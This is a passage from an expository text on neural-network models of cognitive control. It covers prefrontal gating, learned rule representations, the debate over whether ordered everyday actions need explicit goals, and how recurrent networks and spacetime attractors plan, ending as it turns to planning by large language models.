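| 1 | nothing | no | digit |
| A | 1 | no | letter |
| X | 1 and A | yes | letter |
| 2 | 1 and X | no | digit |
| A | 2 and X | no | letter |
| X | 2 and A | no | letter |
| B | 2 and X | no | letter |
| Y | 2 and B | yes | letter |

Both Xs follow an A, but only the first is a target, because the stored digit has changed by the second. The network's weights do not change during the sequence.

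In the models, the stores are small patches of the prefrontal cortex, and the gates are in the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia normally suppress a loop of activity through the prefrontal cortex, and release it for one patch when that patch should take in something new. Learning when to do this is hard because the benefit of storing the 1 appears only several symbols later. The models use a signal based on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in bursts when something unexpectedly predicts a reward. A stored digit that often leads to correct answers comes to predict reward, which strengthens the tendency to store it. O'Reilly and Michael Frank reported in 2006 that such a network learned 1-2-AX.

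Learned gating makes the central executive less mysterious. The gates work without any understanding of the task, and the network learns when to open them without a hand-written policy. But the designers still provide the separate stores and gates, and the way the network learns to use them.

### Rules that nobody wrote in

A gate can control when a network stores a rule only if the network can represent the rule. Earlier modellers had mostly designed these representations by hand. In *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control: Rules Without Symbols* (2005), Rougier, Noelle and colleagues let a network develop its own.

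Each stimulus had a colour, size, shape, position and texture, with four possible values for each. The network learned four tasks: naming a feature, judging whether two stimuli matched, choosing the smaller of two values, and choosing the larger. Only one of these dimensions mattered at a time, and it stayed the same for 200 trials. In some blocks a cue identified the dimension, and in others the network had to find it from feedback. When an expected reward failed to arrive, the gate cleared the prefrontal units that had just been active, so that others could become active. An unexpected reward made the gate lock the current pattern in place.

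After training, each of the 30 prefrontal units responded to a single dimension and to all of its values. For example, one unit might represent shape, whether the object was a circle or a square. Rougier and colleagues attribute this to the gate. In a block about shape, the individual shapes change from trial to trial while the prefrontal pattern stays constant, so the units in that pattern form connections with every shape. The gate often suppresses a unit that responds to both shape and colour, because its response to colour causes errors, so its connections weaken.

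Rougier and colleagues left some features out of each task's training, so the network trained on only 324 of the 1,024 possible stimuli for each task. It answered about 85 percent of the remaining stimuli correctly, making a third as many errors as networks that lacked the gate or the prefrontal layer. When it trained on only two of the four tasks for the same number of trials, it made more than four times as many errors on new stimuli. A network can use a separate set of units for each task when there are few, but with more tasks it does better to share units between them. Networks whose units separated the dimensions more cleanly handled new stimuli better (a correlation of 0.97).

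These stimuli were new only to the particular task, since the network had been trained on their features in the other tasks. Training ran for 200,000 trials. The network answered the training items almost perfectly after about 20,000 trials, but its prefrontal connections took roughly 140,000 to settle, compared with 40,000 for the layer that represents the rest of the cortex. Rougier and colleagues see a parallel with people, whose prefrontal cortex keeps developing into late adolescence.

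Rougier and colleagues then damaged the trained network. For the Stroop task, they gave one dimension a quarter as much practice as the others, to stand for colour naming. Removing 30 percent of the prefrontal units mainly slowed this weaker task, as damage to the left frontal lobe does in patients. For the card-sorting test, the network had to name the relevant feature, and the rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. As they removed more units, perseveration (continuing to follow the old rule) increased much more than other errors.

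Rougier and colleagues' result is better evidence about mechanism than deleting chosen rules from a Soar agent would be, because they removed units from a network they had trained for other purposes. Without the prefrontal units, the network can unlearn the old rule only by slowly changing its weights, so it keeps applying that rule. But they chose how much to remove, and they rescaled the network's processing cycles to match patients' times. The network also cannot attach an arbitrary value to a variable, which Rougier and colleagues present as a difference in kind from symbolic models.

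### Gates as pointers

*Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network that uses gating to attach values to variables. One group of prefrontal patches stores words, and another has patches for the roles of agent, verb and patient. Each role patch stores the location of a word rather than the word itself, like a pointer in computing.

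When the network reads "Bob ate steak" and "ate" arrives with the label "verb", it might store the word in patch 2 and the address of patch 2 in the verb patch. When the network is later asked for the verb, the verb patch signals the basal ganglia to open the output gate of patch 2, which releases "ate". The verb patch never has to represent "ate" itself, so it can handle words it has never held before.

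The task used ten words, each of which could fill any of the three roles, giving 1,000 possible sentences. Kriete and colleagues trained networks on 200 sentences until they were at least 95 percent correct, then tested them on others. The simplest version, which stored each word directly in a patch for its role, handled new combinations of familiar pairings. It failed when a sentence contained two words that had never appeared together in training, because everything it held in memory influenced each answer at once. A version with output gates, which released one word at a time, handled these sentences too. The hardest test used two words that had never been patients in training, and only the network with pointers passed it. A standard recurrent network did badly on all three tests.

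This is the kind of generalisation that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks couldn't explain, and the network learned a good part of it. It learned from feedback which patches to use and when to open their gates. But Kriete and colleagues built in the overall wiring and an address for each patch, and they labelled each word with its role, so the network didn't have to parse sentences. Its pointers work only for locations it has used before, and it can't nest them to arbitrary depth. Kriete and colleagues count such limits in its favour, since people's ability to handle structure is limited too.

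### Many tasks in one network

More recent work has mostly dropped the brain-like parts and trained ordinary recurrent networks on many tasks at once. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 20 tasks of the kind used with laboratory animals, such as moving towards a stimulus, moving away from it, or waiting before responding. A separate input for each task indicated which rule applied. During training, groups of units specialised in different parts of the tasks, although nobody had divided the network into modules. The rule inputs could also be added and subtracted. When given the input for "move away" plus the input for "wait, then move towards" minus the input for "move towards", the network waited and then moved away, without the input for that task.

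In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll and colleagues found that different tasks reuse the same patterns of activity. For example, every task that requires remembering a direction can use the same ring of stable states, with one position for each direction. When the network's units could have only positive activity, particular clusters of units produced these patterns, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. After initial training, the network learned new tasks quickly by rearranging patterns it already had.

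These networks received each rule as an arbitrary code, whereas people can follow a sentence. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) gave networks written instructions instead. A language model already trained on ordinary text turned each instruction into a pattern of activity, and a recurrent network learned to use these patterns across 50 related tasks. On tasks it had never practised, the best version averaged 83 percent correct from the instruction alone. This worked because related instructions produced related activity, so a new sentence could activate a new combination of practised skills. A network could also describe in words a task it had learned from feedback, and a second network could use the description to do the task.

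A network therefore does not have to change its weights to follow a new instruction. It can keep a rule in its activity, replace it on the next trial and, within limits, follow one it has only read. Yang, Driscoll, Riveland and their colleagues mainly studied how well networks perform and how they work internally, though, and the small hand-built Stroop networks remain the better models of human response times.

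Training remains the larger difference from Soar, which follows a new instruction at once but needs hand-written rules to understand it. Rougier and colleagues' network needed tens of thousands of trials to learn what a dimension is, and Riveland and Pouget's relied on a language model trained on a large body of text. The fair comparison is with a child who has spent years learning about shapes, colours and the words for them, not with an adult volunteer who hears "now sort by shape". On that view, the slow learning happens in childhood, and the adult only has to select among rules that the brain can already represent.

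The comparison doesn't help with rules whose parts are new. Soar's working memory can hold a made-up word like "bumblydoodle" as easily as a familiar one, and a rule with a variable will match it immediately. Kriete and colleagues' network can put a word in a role where it has never appeared, but only if the network has already learned a pattern of activity for that word.

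## Do ordered actions need explicit goals?

Sorting a card takes one response, so a network only has to hold a rule until it has made that response. Making a cup of instant coffee takes dozens of steps, and people often can't see from the kitchen which one comes next. For example, coffee looks the same with or without sugar stirred in. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that the same action can be followed by different ones on different occasions, so people can't simply be following a chain in which each action triggers the next. They must also keep track of the sequence as a whole.

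Two groups built models of how people order their actions when making a hot drink. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice, who had criticised Soar in 1995, published a model in 2000 with a separate unit for each goal. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut replied in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004) with a network that has no such units, and argued that practised sequences don't need them.

### Goals above actions

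Cooper and Shallice developed the part of Norman and Shallice's theory in which practised actions compete for control without attention. Their model is a network, but each unit stands for something a person could name. The top unit is a schema, or stored procedure, for preparing instant coffee. Its three goals are to get the coffee grounds, the milk and the sugar into the cup. One or more schemas serve each goal; for example, the sugar can come from a packet or a bowl. These schemas have smaller goals, such as holding or opening something, and the lowest level consists of simple actions such as picking up, tearing and pouring.

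Activation flows down from each schema to those below it. Schemas that could do the same job inhibit one another, so the model selects either the packet or the bowl. A schema receives activation from above only after the steps that should precede it are complete. Simple actions switch off as soon as the model has performed them, while a higher schema stays active until its goals are met.

The model leaves out steps when activation from above is weakened and repeats steps when inhibition between schemas is weakened. It reproduced many of the errors that clinicians see in action disorganisation syndrome, in which brain damage leaves people unable to carry out everyday tasks in order.

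Botvinick and Plaut found the range of these results impressive but thought the model assumed too much. For example, it checks whether earlier steps are complete, but the modellers did not explain how a brain would do this. They also built the hierarchy into the model. Existing theories of how people might learn a hierarchy require the learner to know in advance where each sequence starts and ends, but there is evidence that people often work this out from their knowledge of the sequences.

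They also asked how the model would represent a waiter serving three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single unit for adding sugar can't vary the amount, and separate units don't capture that the waiter does nearly the same thing each time.

### A network that learns the order

Botvinick and Plaut used a simple recurrent network whose input units describe the object it is looking at and the object it is holding. These connect to a hidden layer of 50 units, which connects to 19 output units, one for each action. Some actions change the world, such as pouring, while others only move the gaze, such as looking at the spoon. The network carries out the action whose output unit is most active, applying it to whatever it is looking at. A small simulated kitchen then updates the objects and supplies the next input.

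The hidden layer also receives its own activity from the previous step. Four steps from one of the 37-step coffee sequences show why it needs this:

| Step | Looking at | Holding | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | stir |
| 11 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | look at the sugar |
| 21 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | stir |
| 22 | cup of brown liquid | spoon | look at the cream carton |

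The input is the same at all four steps, so a network without feedback would give the same response each time. With feedback, the hidden pattern also depends on earlier steps, so it can differ at each step and lead to a different action.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of making coffee, with the sugar before or after the cream and from a packet or a bowl, and two versions of making tea, with sugar but no cream. The network chose an action at each step, and backpropagation adjusted the weights when the choice was wrong. To represent the general knowledge of objects that people get from other tasks, they mixed in 267 single-step examples. Each example showed one physically possible arrangement of the objects and listed every action that would make sense there. Training took 20,000 passes through the whole set, although the network was choosing correctly after about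 10,000.

They then let the network act without correction. In 200 runs, an extra input signalled coffee or tea on the first step only, and the network made the right drink every time. In 100 runs without the signal, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. Every run matched one of the six training sequences exactly.

The network keeps its place through its hidden patterns. While it adds sugar from a packet, the patterns pass through nearly the same series of states for tea as for coffee, but slightly shifted. The shift records which drink it is making, and other small shifts record whether the sugar is already in. After separate training on the waiter's three orders, the network made all of them without error, using very similar patterns for the steps they share. It doesn't have to treat the routines as either the same or different. Botvinick and Plaut conclude that schemas may describe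 the behaviour well, but "the system itself contains no schemas at all".

### What noise does to it

Botvinick and Plaut simulated mistakes by adding random noise to the hidden layer after each step. They used a little noise to represent distraction and a lot to represent brain damage.

With a little noise, the network usually completed each part of the task correctly but sometimes went on to the wrong part. It added sugar twice, skipped the cream, or put cream in the tea. These slips resemble that of the man who set out to drive to work and put on his gardening boots. The network puts cream in the tea because its hidden pattern after sugaring tea is close to its pattern after sugaring coffee, and noise can push it from the first to the second. People tend to slip from a less practised task into a more practised one, and so did the network. The odds of putting cream in the tea rose from 0.02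 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training to 0.07 when they had been equally common and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common.

With more noise, the parts themselves fell apart. Botvinick and Plaut counted actions that didn't belong to any completed part of the task, a measure that clinicians had used with patients:

| Noise (variance) | Share of stray actions |
|---|---|
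| 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 3% |
| 0.30 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 58% |

In one patient, about half of the actions were strays a month after the disorder began, and the share fell gradually over the following weeks. But the hierarchical model's behavior changed abruptly as Cooper and Shallice weakened the flow of activation from above. The model also failed to reproduce two other findings. Omissions make up a larger share of the errors in patients who make more errors, and people sometimes repeat a whole part of a task after doing something else in between. The network reproduced both findings with only one kind of damage.

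The network matches the patient data more closely in direction than in size. With noise at 0.20, omissions made up 77 percent of the network's errors. In studies of patients, they made up about 30 to 40 percent overall, but a large majority among the worst affected. Botvinick and Plaut acknowledge that data on everyday routines were scarce and often anecdotal.

Better evidence comes from a prediction about interruptions. Halfway through adding the cream, the network's next action doesn't depend on whether the sugar is in, and its patterns for the two cases are at their most similar. Noise at that point can therefore swap one pattern for the other, but the mistake appears only when the network has to select the next subtask. People should thus make more errors after an interruption in the middle of a subtask than after one near its end. Botvinick and Bylsma found this when they interrupted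 people who were making cup after cup of coffee.

### Two ways to get the sugar in

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, compared the two models using further simulations. They took Botvinick and Plaut to be claiming that schemas and goals are by-products that describe routine behaviour without causing it. They argued that both the network and this position face difficulties, and concluded that a theory can account for the flexibility of people's action sequences only if explicit schemas and goals play a causal role in it.

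Adding sugar to coffee is a convenient test of this. In the hierarchy, the packet and the bowl are two means to one goal, so the bowl can serve the goal if there is no packet. A new source, such as a jar, needs only one more schema under the same goal. The network also uses the packet and the bowl interchangeably, but it had trained on both in the same situations, and nothing in it marks them as two ways of achieving one result. If it had only sugared coffee from packets, the single-step examples would have taught it that one can scoop from a sugar bowl, but not that scooping could replace tearing a packet.

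Botvinick and Plaut had partly anticipated this. They reported that networks of this kind can infer that two sequences are equivalent and swap them to produce a sequence they were not trained on. However, this observation was unpublished, so it is much weaker evidence for their view than their main simulations.

The network also can't check its result against a goal. In one noisy run it opened the sugar bowl, picked up the spoon and started stirring without adding any sugar. It then added the cream, drank the coffee and signalled that it had finished. After an error, the network tends to drift back into a familiar sequence, which gets it to the end of the task but doesn't repair the omission. People make such slips too, but they can notice that the coffee tastes bitter and add sugar.

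The training set is another weak point. As noise increases, the network falls back on actions that suit many situations, such as picking things up and putting them down, and omits specific ones such as peeling open a carton. This is one of Botvinick and Plaut's two explanations for the rising share of omissions. It depends on the 267 single-step examples, where general actions appear most often. This bias towards general actions may be realistic, since badly affected patients spend a lot of time toying with objects. But the modellers chose the examples rather than sampling them from anyone's life, so a match with patients partly reflects that choice. Cooper and Shallice's own model has a similar weakness, because they wired in the hierarchy and the order of its steps.

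### Details or theory?

Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that the critique, though careful and constructive, mistook superficial details of the program for the theory and underestimated what recurrent networks as a class can compute. The distinction between program and theory is reasonable. Their theory is that learned patterns of activity, spread over many units, keep track of where a person is in a task. It doesn't depend on having exactly 50 hidden units or one output unit per action, which they had called a matter of convenience. They had also dropped an extra learning constraint from the original network and obtained equivalent results.

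Botvinick and Plaut answered some of the criticisms by adjusting their network. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, denied that their objections concerned only details, questioned several of the adjustments, and complained that Botvinick and Plaut had not considered how the changes might interact. This last complaint is serious, because even if each change fixes a problem on its own, a network with all of them might no longer do everything the original did, including producing the right errors.

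Appealing to recurrent networks as a class also makes the theory harder to test. If some network of this kind can produce almost any sequence, the success or failure of any one network is weak evidence about the theory. Cooper and Shallice had raised much the same difficulty about Soar. The test with interruptions is more valuable because it depends on how this sort of network stores its place in a task, and the result could have gone the other way.

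### Routine and new action

Botvinick and Plaut meant their network to explain routine behaviour. They accepted that planning, problem solving, correcting errors and coordinating several tasks would probably require additions, such as a component that predicts the outcome of an action before the network takes it. They also agreed that people sometimes use explicit goals, and suggested that extra units could represent a desired state of the world. They thought much of problem solving might still consist of familiar mental routines, but they didn't simulate any.

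Cooper and Shallice's hierarchy also covers routine action, since their theory leaves new situations to the supervisory system. That system works by boosting schemas. The network has no schemas to boost, so a planner would have to influence it some other way, perhaps through an input like the one that signals coffee or tea. In their final reply, Cooper and Shallice were still disputing how routine and deliberate control fit together.

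The disagreement is partly about what counts as a goal. The signal for coffee lasts one step, but its effect persists in the network's hidden patterns until the drink is finished, so in that sense the network keeps track of what it is making. But it has no separate description of the intended result that it could compare with the cup in front of it or use to choose between methods it has never practised. The simulations make a good case that a person can complete a practised sequence without such a description, even when the sequence looks organised around goals. They give much less reason to think that she could do without one when the sugar bowl is empty and she has to find a substitute.

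## Can a recurrent neural network plan?

A person who finds the sugar bowl empty has to plan, which means working out in advance a sequence of actions that leads to her goal. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee network wasn't meant to do this. Other modellers built networks that solve the standard planning puzzles, the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi, but at first they put most of the solution in by hand.

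### Hand-wired networks for the tower puzzles

Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux arranged their network in three levels, for whole plans, operations and single gestures. *A hierarchical neuronal network for planning behavior* (1997) reports that the network passes the Tower of London test and, when damaged, fails much as patients with prefrontal lesions do.

In 2002 Thad Polk and colleagues proposed that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds subgoals, such as getting a ball out of the way, which favour some moves over others. Their Tower of London model was only partly a neural network, because a non-neural component had to read off the chosen move, make it and reset the network. Simen, Polk and colleagues (2004) explain this in *A computational account of latency impairments in problem solving by Parkinson's patients*, and present a new model that does all of it with network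 units. Some units represent the positions of the balls and others the goal, and both sets add support for particular moves. If no move is selected within a certain time, a timing circuit triggers a subgoal, much as Soar creates a substate when a decision stalls.

The timing circuit also offers an explanation of why people with Parkinson's disease take longer than others to make their first move on problems that need more than three moves, but not on easier ones. When Simen and colleagues weaken a connection in the circuit, the model takes longer to set a subgoal. Easier problems don't need subgoals, so the model solves them at its usual speed.

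In *Neural Cognitive Modelling* (2011), Stewart and Eliasmith built a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 150,000 simulated spiking neurons, whose properties they set from measurements of the matching brain areas. To remember several goals at once, the model binds each disk to its peg with a compressed relative of Smolensky's method. With one free parameter, its pauses between moves resemble those of expert human solvers on runs without mistakes. But Stewart and Eliasmith took its strategy from a 1975 paper by Herbert Simon, translated it into 19 if-then rules, and calculated the connections that would carry them out. The model is good evidence that neurons could run such rules at roughly human speed, but it doesn't explain how people learn them.

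### Search written around a network

Another way to get a network to plan is to place it inside a conventional search program. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, works this way. Its network takes one position and returns a few promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these to decide which lines of play to explore, records how they turned out, and chooses the move. A later program, MuZero, also learns to predict the results of its actions, but people still wrote its search procedure.

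Programs such as AlphaZero play far better than any person, but they don't show that a network can plan, because an ordinary symbolic algorithm compares the possible futures. The network supplies something closer to a strong player's intuition about a position.

### A network that learns to look ahead

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on the game by reward alone. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box on a target, and a small penalty for every step. It had no search procedure and no built-in description of how boxes move. Its three recurrent layers were arranged as grids like the board, and it updated them three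 times before each move.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 percent of new levels. Three other networks designed to imitate planning methods such as tree search solved 84, 57 and 56 percent. However, a large network with no recurrence solved 96 percent, so a high score alone isn't proof that a network plans.

Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioural signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from fairly little data, and doing better with more time. Their network had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. When they forced it to stand still for a few steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, it solved about 5 percent more of them. The board hadn't changed, so the network had evidently used the time to compute something.

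In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design for 250 million steps and examined it in three stages.

To look for a plan, the researchers first tested whether the network's activity at each square predicted which way it would next push a box off that square, if at all. They used probes, simple classifiers that multiply the activity of the 32 units at a square by a set of weights. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When plotted as arrows, the predictions from the network's activity usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves.

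The probes showed the network building its plans by extending several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the network had to wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves steadily improved over those steps.

A probe may pick up something that the network doesn't use, so the third stage was to change the plan. Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels in which the network then completed the long route, depending on which layer they altered, with random patterns of similar size for comparison:

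| Layer | Player's route | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network follows an internal plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples in which the network seems to switch plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found plans that drive the network's moves and improve with computation, and reports that the network sometimes delays an irreversible push to gain time. But it found no signal of how good each plan was, and the network's thinking time didn't track the effort of A*, a standard search algorithm. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that certain sets of units store future moves, and that learned connections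 extend a route from one square to the next and can backtrack.

The designers did help the network by making each place in its memory correspond to a square of the board. A recurrent network without this layout solved only 74 percent of levels. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. None of this work compares the network with human players, who can start on a new level after hearing the rules.

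### Learning when to stop and think

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, compared a network with people. They had 94 volunteers play an online game on a 16-square maze whose opposite edges joined up. Each round lasted 20 seconds and had new walls and a hidden reward. Each time a player reached the reward, the game moved her to a random square, and she had to return to the reward as often as she could in the time left. Stopping to think left players less time to earn money. They thought for longer when they were further from the reward, and before the first move of each return.

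The model is a recurrent network of 100 units. At each step it can make a move, which takes 400 milliseconds of game time, or imagine a route, which takes 120. To imagine a route, it samples up to eight moves from its current tendencies and uses a learned model of the maze to predict where each would lead. The network then receives the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal.

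The network became more likely to take the first step of an imagined route if the route reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. The weights stayed fixed after training, so an imagined route changed only the network's activity. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar built in the ability to imagine routes, and over 8 million training rounds the network learned when to use it, eventually doing so on about 30 percent of its steps. It collected fewer rewards when they prevented it from imagining routes, or when they kept the number of imagined routes the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned to pause when pausing was worth the delay.

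The model paused in much the same situations as people did, but the correlation was weak. Its probability of pausing correlated with people's thinking times at 0.19, while distance to the goal alone correlated with them at 0.27. After controlling for distance, the model's correlation fell to 0.07, which is still above chance. Most of the agreement comes from both people and the model thinking longer about longer routes, which almost any theory of planning would predict.

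The comparison with rats is more distinctive. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, has neurons that fire when an animal is in particular places. When a rat pauses, these neurons sometimes fire in a rapid sequence, called a replay, that traces a path. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar reanalysed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a home location in mazes with changing walls. The replayed paths crossed walls less often than chance would predict and passed through home more often. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's next move was more likely to match the replay's first step. This link was absent on trials when the rat couldn't know where the reward was.

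Successive replays during one pause also became more likely to reach home, as if each one improved the plan. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because a rat might stop replaying once it has found a good route, and that would change which replays are left to count. The rats didn't pause longer when home was further away, perhaps because they had to wait for the next reward anyway.

The network controls when it simulates a route, but each simulated route starts from its current position and follows the choices it would normally make. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a network that also selects which computation to do next. In a multi-step planning task, it learned something like best-first search, which always extends the most promising route found so far, and it reproduced patterns in where people looked while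 planning. A separate module, supplied by the modellers, returns the result of each computation.

### Settling on a plan

All these models that imagine routes do so one piece at a time. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a network that works on every step of a plan at once. The idea comes partly from recordings of monkeys and mice that have to carry out a remembered sequence. In these recordings, a different group of prefrontal neurons represents each step, and all the groups are active together.

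Their network is an attractor, meaning its connections pull its activity into one of a set of stable patterns. In the brain's sense of direction, for example, neurons for similar headings excite one another and neurons for different headings inhibit one another, so activity settles on one heading. In the new network, which they call a spacetime attractor, each stable pattern is a whole route.

One of their first demonstrations uses a three-by-three grid with a single goal. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 3 along the top row, 4 to 6 along the middle and 7 to 9 along the bottom. The agent is on square 1 and has to move at every step, and there will be a reward on square 3 in two moves' time.

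1. *Units.* There is a unit for every combination of a square and a time, such as "on square 2 after one move". With nine squares and three times (now, after one move and after two), that makes 27 units.
2. *Connections.* Units for adjoining squares at neighbouring times excite each other, so "square 1 now" supports "square 2 after one move". Units for different squares at the same time inhibit one another, because nobody can be in two places at once.
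3. *Inputs.* One input holds the present fixed at square 1. Another gives each unit the reward that will be available at its square at its time.
4. *Settling.* The activity changes until it is stable.

At that point the activity *r* of each unit satisfies

*r* ∝ e^(*βR*) × (activity of adjoining squares one step earlier) × (activity of adjoining squares one step later)

where *R* is the reward for that square at that time and *β* sets how much rewards count. At the first and last times, one of the two neighbouring terms drops out. The network rescales the activity so that it adds up to 1 at each time. Because the terms multiply, a square needs support from both sides. It must be reachable from the squares before it, and the squares after it must be reachable from it.

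Suppose for simplicity that the reward multiplies a unit's activity by 20. Only squares 2 and 4 adjoin square 1, so at first they share the activity for the first move equally. Square 3, though, adjoins square 2 and not square 4. As activity gathers on square 3 for the second move, it supports square 2, which in turn supports square 3:

| Round | Square 2 after one move | Square 4 after one move | Square 3 after two moves |
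|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Settled | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The real network changes gradually, not in whole rounds. With the values that Jensen, Doohan and colleagues used in their goal tasks, the reward would multiply activity by about 49,000, so practically all the activity would end up on the route through square 2. The agent reads its next move from the units for one move ahead. After it moves, the whole pattern shifts along by one step, so the agent doesn't have to plan again.

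If two routes are equally good, they compete, and random noise determines which one wins. If one is shorter, the network reliably settles on it, unless the network's activity starts close to the longer route, in which case it stays there.

### Four tasks and two simpler learners

Because the network has separate units for each time, it can also represent rewards that change over time. A commuter might need to be at the bank before it shuts and on the platform when her train leaves. To test how much this matters, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues compared the network, in mazes of 16 squares, with two learning methods that neuroscientists often use as models of the brain. Temporal-difference learning keeps one running estimate of how good each place is. The successor representation stores how often an agent in one place can expect to visit each other place, and combines this with the current rewards.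 They measured how often each method chose the best first move.

| Task | Temporal-difference learning | Successor representation | Spacetime attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| The goal changes between trials | Fails | Solves it | Solves it |
| The goal moves during a trial | Fails | Fails | Solves it |
| Rewards vary at random with place and time | Fails | Fails | Solves it |

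The two rivals were unlikely to do well on the last two tasks, because neither represents when a reward will be available. A method that does, such as working backwards from the last move to calculate the value of every place at every time, would choose perfectly. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues use such an agent in a later comparison. The four tasks show that a planner needs to represent time, but other designs that represent time would pass them too.

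The better argument for the attractor is that ordinary networks learned something very similar. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 800 units on the fourth task, showing them the best next move and penalising high activity and large weights. Although the networks weren't trained to represent later moves, a simple decoder could read the whole future route from a network's activity. The connections between units for consecutive times correlated at 0.91 with the layout of the maze the network had learned, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. A strong push towards one square on a second-best route switched the network's entire plan to that route, including steps that the push hadn't directly changed.

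The trained networks didn't match the hand-built attractor perfectly. When the push ended, they went back to the best route, while the attractor stayed on the other one. Networks trained on a fixed or moving goal didn't reliably develop a spacetime attractor, and solved their tasks with less activity. The result suggests that a network will come to use a spacetime attractor if it often has to plan around rewards that vary in both place and time, not that planning requires one.

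A network with a fixed map in its connections would be severely limited if it had to relearn the map for every new maze. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues therefore trained networks on mazes whose walls changed on every trial, with the walls as an extra input. These networks did nearly as well as networks trained on a single maze. Their units represented moves between squares, and the input for a wall inhibited the moves that the wall blocked. This is similar to how a task unit selects a pathway in the Stroop network.

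### Searching and settling

Soar tries imagined moves one after another, while the attractor evaluates all routes of a given length at the same time. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues let it run for the same length of time before every move, regardless of the number of routes. This speed requires more units and more training.

By a rough count, an attractor network for the three-disk Tower of Hanoi would need 216 units, one for each of the 27 arrangements at each of the eight times from start to finish. With ten disks, it would need about 60 million. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues suggest stacking networks so that one plans in large steps and another fills in the details, which greatly reduces the number of units. People also plan this way, and so does Soar when it breaks an operator down in a substate.

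The need for training is harder to avoid. A Soar agent can start searching a new puzzle once it has rules for the legal moves. The attractor can plan only over steps that its connections already contain. The version for changing mazes can handle new walls, but it was trained on 50 million trials in grids of the same 16 squares. The connections also have to be accurate. If they wrongly link two distant places, the attractor can settle on a route that jumps from one to the other. For these reasons, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues think that the brain uses both methods, with fast settling in familiar surroundings and slow search in new ones. Deliberate thought, as psychologists usually test it, is mostly slow search.

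The theory also assumes that the planner already knows what every place will be worth at every time, though learning this is often the hard part. For example, a commuter choosing between two unfamiliar routes doesn't know how long either will take. The basic network also can't handle actions that change what is possible later, such as picking up a key that opens a door, although Jensen, Doohan and colleagues outline an extension that might.

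They acknowledge that existing data don't allow a direct test of the theory. They predict, for example, that stimulating the neurons for a place three moves ahead should make an animal more likely to go there three moves later. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) describes a related model that reproduces neural activity from three earlier studies. Like theirs, it infers a whole plan at once, with one level for abstract steps and another for movements.

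People solving the four-disk Tower of Hanoi in 15 moves pause before the first, ninth and thirteenth. A network that settled on all 15 moves at the start would explain only the first pause. Two stacked networks might also pause whenever the lower one begins a new stretch of the plan, but Jensen, Doohan and colleagues didn't model the puzzle or compare the time their network takes to settle with the time people take to think.

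## Can large language models plan?

The attractor and Sokoban networks planned only in small worlds where they had trained for millions of steps. A large language model, a very large neural network trained to predict text, can attempt a new puzzle after reading a description of it. Researchers have argued since about 2022 over whether such models can plan a solution, and the models have changed a great deal in that time.

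### Text as working memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. The weights stay the same throughout. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) describes a simple case, a small language model trained only on planning problems and their solutions. It writes "put-on", then "BlockA", then "BlockB", which together make one action, and continues until it produces a marker that ends the plan.

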